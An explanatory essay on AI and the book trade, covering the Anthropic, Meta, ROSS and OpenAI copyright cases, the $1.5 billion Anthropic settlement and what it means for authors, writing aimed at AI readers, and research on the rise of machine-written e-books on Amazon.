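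Writer Beware (2025) reports that Amazon regards the feature as an extension of the existing Kindle search box and says it needs no licence. Amazon also says that it uses the book's text only as a prompt, and neither keeps the text nor trains the model on it. The Guild replies that Amazon is turning books into something like annotated editions, a new format for which it should negotiate rights. Authors can't opt out, review the answers or correct mistakes, according to *What's The Fuss Over Amazon's 'Ask This Book'*.

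The Guild's complaint about control is stronger than its complaint about money. Unlike a search box, which finds the author's own words, this feature writes new ones, so a reader may find a misreading of an argument inside the book and blame the author for it. The loss of income is probably small for now, because most people who use the feature have already bought or borrowed the book, and few publishers sell annotated editions of ordinary titles. An author whose publisher does sell a study edition could lose more.

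### How books get into models

Even a book with few human readers has value to an AI company as training text. Developers have bought, licensed and pirated books, and a lawsuit against Anthropic showed how that company built its collection. Willison, in *Anthropic wins a major fair use victory for AI*, recounts from the judgment that Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, an online collection of pirated books, in early 2021. Anthropic later downloaded millions more books from the pirate libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It also bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

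The authors sued for copyright infringement, and Anthropic claimed fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. Copying for a "transformative" purpose, meaning to make something new instead of reproducing the original, counts heavily in the copier's favour.

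In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. He called training on books "transformative – spectacularly so", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic won a fair use hearing*. Publishers Weekly reported that buying a copy later didn't excuse the earlier piracy, though it might reduce the damages.

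Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but on much narrower grounds. He agreed that the use was highly transformative, because training turns books into statistical patterns for a general tool (summarised in Taft's *Two Federal Judges Rule In Separate Cases*). But the 13 authors had too little evidence that Meta had harmed them. His decision bound only those authors, who he wrote had "made the wrong arguments", according to the law firm McDermott. The law professor Contreras (2026) summarises Chhabria's view as "usually not fair use", with Meta winning because of the authors' poor lawyering.

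The two judges disagreed about which harms count. In copyright cases, courts usually ask whether people will buy the copy in place of the original. Chhabria suggested a wider harm, "market dilution", in which AI-generated works flood the market for the books used in training, as Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) explains. Suppose a romance reader buys 30 novels a year, and ten of them are now machine-written. None of the ten copies any particular novel, but human novelists have lost a third of her purchases. Alsup had compared this complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought the comparison was poor because no schoolchild can produce an endless supply of competing books.

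### The cases of 2026

The AI company ROSS Intelligence lost on appeal in September 2026 over the copying of legal notes, which are very different from novels. Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, puts these short notes above court judgments to summarise their points of law. ROSS wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions, so it had contractors write about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and passages from judgments that answered it well or badly. The contractors based many of the questions on Westlaw's notes, and a lower court found that they had copied 2,243 of the notes.

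In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the appeal judges held that ROSS's use of Westlaw's material wasn't fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a very similar purpose. ROSS had advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to ROSS.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the "merger" doctrine, under which nobody can own the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways. The objection is somewhat persuasive, because Westlaw's editors generally follow the judge's own language.

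The ruling helps publishers of reference works most. A company that trains an assistant on a medical handbook, and then sells it to the handbook's customers, looks much like ROSS. The ruling gives less protection to a novelist whose book was one of millions used to train a general model. ROSS's software wasn't generative, since it only returned passages from existing judgments. The decision also doesn't bind the federal court in New York that is hearing the largest case about books.

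That case began in September 2023, when the Authors Guild and a group of writers that came to include John Grisham, Jonathan Franzen and George R.R. Martin sued OpenAI. In September 2026 they asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft without a trial. They argue that the companies built their business on piracy and that "a torrent of AI-generated books of all types" is now displacing human authors (Authors Guild, 2026). Microsoft (2026) answers that books are one part of a large and varied body of training text, and that the writers have struggled to find evidence of the harms they fear.

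The US Justice Department sided with OpenAI, telling the court that training on copyrighted text is fair use in both the book and newspaper cases. It called Chhabria's reasoning about the market "deeply flawed", partly because people use language models to create things (IPWatchdog, *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security*, 2026). The brief is only advisory (Insurance Journal, *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case*, 2026). Both sides finished their written arguments in November, and Stein will hold a hearing before he decides (Authors Guild, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*, 2026).

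The case may depend partly on whether AI companies could have paid for the books. If publishers can sell licences for training, a developer that copies books for free deprives them of that income. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told the court that robust markets for such licences already exist. The law professor Matthew Sag (2026) argues in an amicus brief that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible, and that deals a company signs to get access to text or avoid a lawsuit don't prove there is a wider market.

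Some books have been licensed for AI training. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per title to let a technology company train on their older nonfiction books for three years. Sag is surely right about billions of web pages, many of which have no owner anyone could find. His argument is weaker for books, which name their author and publisher, and the Anthropic settlement shows that they can be found.

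### What an author gets

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over its pirated copies of books, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The settlement lists more than 482,000 books (Fortune, 2026). The administrators reached rights holders for 99.5% of them (Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026), and about 91% have been claimed (Fortune, 2026). The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $102 million, which leaves roughly $3,200 for each claimed book before administrative costs. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in 2027 (Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026).

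Authors often have to share the money with their publishers, under their contracts or a default split. The table assumes that an author earns $2 per copy sold.

| What the author receives | Amount | Equivalent sales |
|---|---|---|
| the settlement, at about $3,000 a work | $3,000 | 1,500 copies |
| the settlement, shared equally with a publisher | $1,500 | 750 copies |
| the HarperCollins offer, for three years | $2,500 | 1,250 copies |
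| a royalty on one new copy that a developer buys and scans | $2 | 1 copy |

Under Alsup's ruling, a developer owes the author nothing beyond the ordinary royalty if it buys the book new, and nothing at all if it buys the book second-hand. The $3,000 is compensation for piracy, so authors can't expect it from companies that buy the books. The settlement covers only what Anthropic did before late August 2025. Authors can still sue over later conduct, or over what its models write.

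A flat fee of $3,000 per book best suits the authors whom assistants hurt least. For a book that has stopped selling, the fee is unexpected income. An author who sells 1,000 copies a year and loses a fifth of those sales to assistants loses $400 a year, so the fee makes up for seven and a half years of losses if the author keeps all of it. But an author whose advice book falls from 100,000 copies a year to 20,000, a drop as steep as the one Tim Ferriss reported, loses $160,000 a year.

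A fee of $3,000 per book would cost a developer $12 billion for four million books, the number in the dataset that Google researchers described in 2022. Only a handful of companies could afford that, so a victory for authors might also leave fewer competing assistants.

### Writing for models to read

Some writers treat AI models as readers. In *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*, Cowen (2025) advises all writers to count AIs as part of their audience, because AIs are already reading their work. He argues that writers can teach models things or persuade them.

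He also hopes AIs will remember him after his human readers are gone. In a passage of the column that HeraldNet reprinted, he argues that people eventually forget even famous thinkers, but AIs will not, having absorbed their work and built a picture of how they thought. Descendants could then ask an AI what a great-grandfather believed instead of looking through old books. He began posting about unremarkable periods of his life, such as ages four to seven, so that a future AI could write a good biography of him (Marginal Revolution's *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025)).

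The Common Reader's *Is writing for AI the future of writing* places Cowen's writing for AI in an old tradition, since poets once wrote for immortal fame and people still read Horace. Some readers objected that the AIs worth writing for don't yet exist, because a model that can't appreciate a poem can't recommend it to anyone. That objection is weakening as models improve. But Horace's readers read his own poems, while people who ask an assistant about Cowen in 2125 may get a plausible imitation of him and will have little way of telling which parts came from him.

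Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* gives three aims of writing for AIs: helping them learn what the writer knows, persuading them of the writer's beliefs, and letting them recreate the writer later. The idea left the blogger, Scott Alexander, "mostly muddled and occasionally creeped out".

Whether any of this works depends on how much one book can affect a model. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. A 90,000-word book is about 120,000 tokens, or one part in 125 million, so one more book arguing for free trade will hardly change what a model writes about trade. A book has much more influence if it contains something found in hardly any other text, such as the miner's memories of the strike. The best books to write for models would therefore be much like the ones Cowen expects people to keep reading.

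People worry about the motive as much as the method. Writers who hope to change a model's opinions want to influence its users without their knowledge, which is less honest than persuading readers through a book with the author's name on it. Companies selling products have the same opportunity and much bigger budgets.

People who write for models also give up most of the credit. An assistant that answers from memory may pass on an author's idea to a million people without naming her. That may be acceptable to someone like Cowen, who mainly wants his ideas to spread, but it isn't to a young historian who needs a reputation to get a job.

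The technology writer Kevin Kelly predicts that authors will soon pay AI companies to include their books in training. Jonathan Corbet, a journalist who covers Linux, quoted this prediction with dismay. Businesses already pay marketing firms to get them mentioned in AI answers, so a consultant who writes a book to attract clients might well pay for this too. Authors who live on royalties would have nothing to pay with. A developer that sold places in its training text would also have a reason to include bad books, which would make its assistant worse.

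Slashdot's *What Happens When Humans Start Writing for AI* quotes a bleak reason for writing for AIs from The American Scholar: "unlike most humans, AIs still read." The line is fair as a joke about how little people read, but a model needs only one copy of a book.

### Books that models write

Readers now have far more books to choose from, most of them partly or wholly machine-written. The number of e-books released on Amazon each month rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to more than 300,000 by late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026). Releases in travel and in sports and outdoors rose more than fivefold. One company offers to help customers publish a "human-level book in under 30 minutes".

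The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel asked whether readers gain anything from this. They published their method in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026) and have revised the paper several times since. They used a sample of 333,000 e-books that represents the roughly ten million released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025, and a full count of 479,000 books in eight smaller subject areas. They measured quality by the number of people who had rated each book, adjusted for how long it had been on sale.

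Average quality fell, but that alone doesn't mean readers are worse off. Suppose 1,000 mysteries come out each month and 100 are worth finishing. If AI raises the total to 3,000, of which 150 are worth finishing, the share of good ones halves but there are 50 more of them. Readers gain if they can find the extra 50, though someone who picks a mystery at random does worse. The real pattern was similar outside the very top, with the 200th-best new book in a category each month better than it used to be and the top 100 unchanged.

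Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the effect on consumer surplus, the benefit readers get from books beyond what they pay. If quality had fallen to its new level without a rise in releases, surplus would have dropped by 13%. With the actual rise in releases, it grew by about 5%, and it would grow by about 10% if releases reached three times their old rate. In the January 2026 version of their paper, they expected a long-run gain of a quarter to a half. The newest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain from AI books as "only modestly" positive.

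For the later versions they ran AI-detection software on more than 50,000 titles. It found almost no AI text in books up to 2022, then AI text in 30% of new books in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025 (Conversable Economist, 2026). Most AI books had very few readers, though the gap in readership between them and human-written books narrowed. If 60% of 300,000 monthly releases contain AI text, about 120,000 a month don't, which is roughly what authors were releasing before ChatGPT, so AI books have added to human writing rather than replaced it.

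The authors suing OpenAI say that machine-written books are displacing them, but Reimers and Waldfogel found in one version of their paper that AI had not displaced authors who were active before language models. Authors can keep publishing while earning less, however, so the fall in revenue per selling book that Chakrabarty and Liu found among self-published novels is better evidence of market dilution. For a judge weighing harm to a market, income matters more than the number of titles.

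The number of ratings also measures popularity, not accuracy. A foraging guide that misidentifies a mushroom could collect many ratings before anybody noticed. Machine-written travel guides are a particularly poor bargain, since the buyer pays for text that an assistant would write for free and tailor to her dates and budget.

Bookshops and libraries have seen much less of this. American copyright registrations for books and similar works were about the same in 2024 as in 2020, and the number of new ISBNs, the codes the trade uses to identify books, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. The extra titles are mostly e-books on Amazon, which has the most power to limit them. In 2023 it restricted self-publishers to three new titles a day and began asking them to declare AI-generated text, though it didn't show shoppers the answers. That limit still allows more than 1,000 titles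 a year, and at half an hour a book, reaching it would take an hour and a half a day.

Writers who don't use AI would like readers to know it. In a 2025 survey of 1,229 authors that Reimers and Waldfogel cite, 45% used AI to help with their work and 48% neither used it nor planned to. More than three-quarters of those who didn't use it thought it unethical. The Authors Guild offers a "Human Authored" certification mark for books written by a person, with minor help such as spell-checking allowed. The scheme relies on authors' honesty. Publishers could check with detection software, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of human writing, it would flag about 1,200 of the 120,000 human-written e-books that come out each month.
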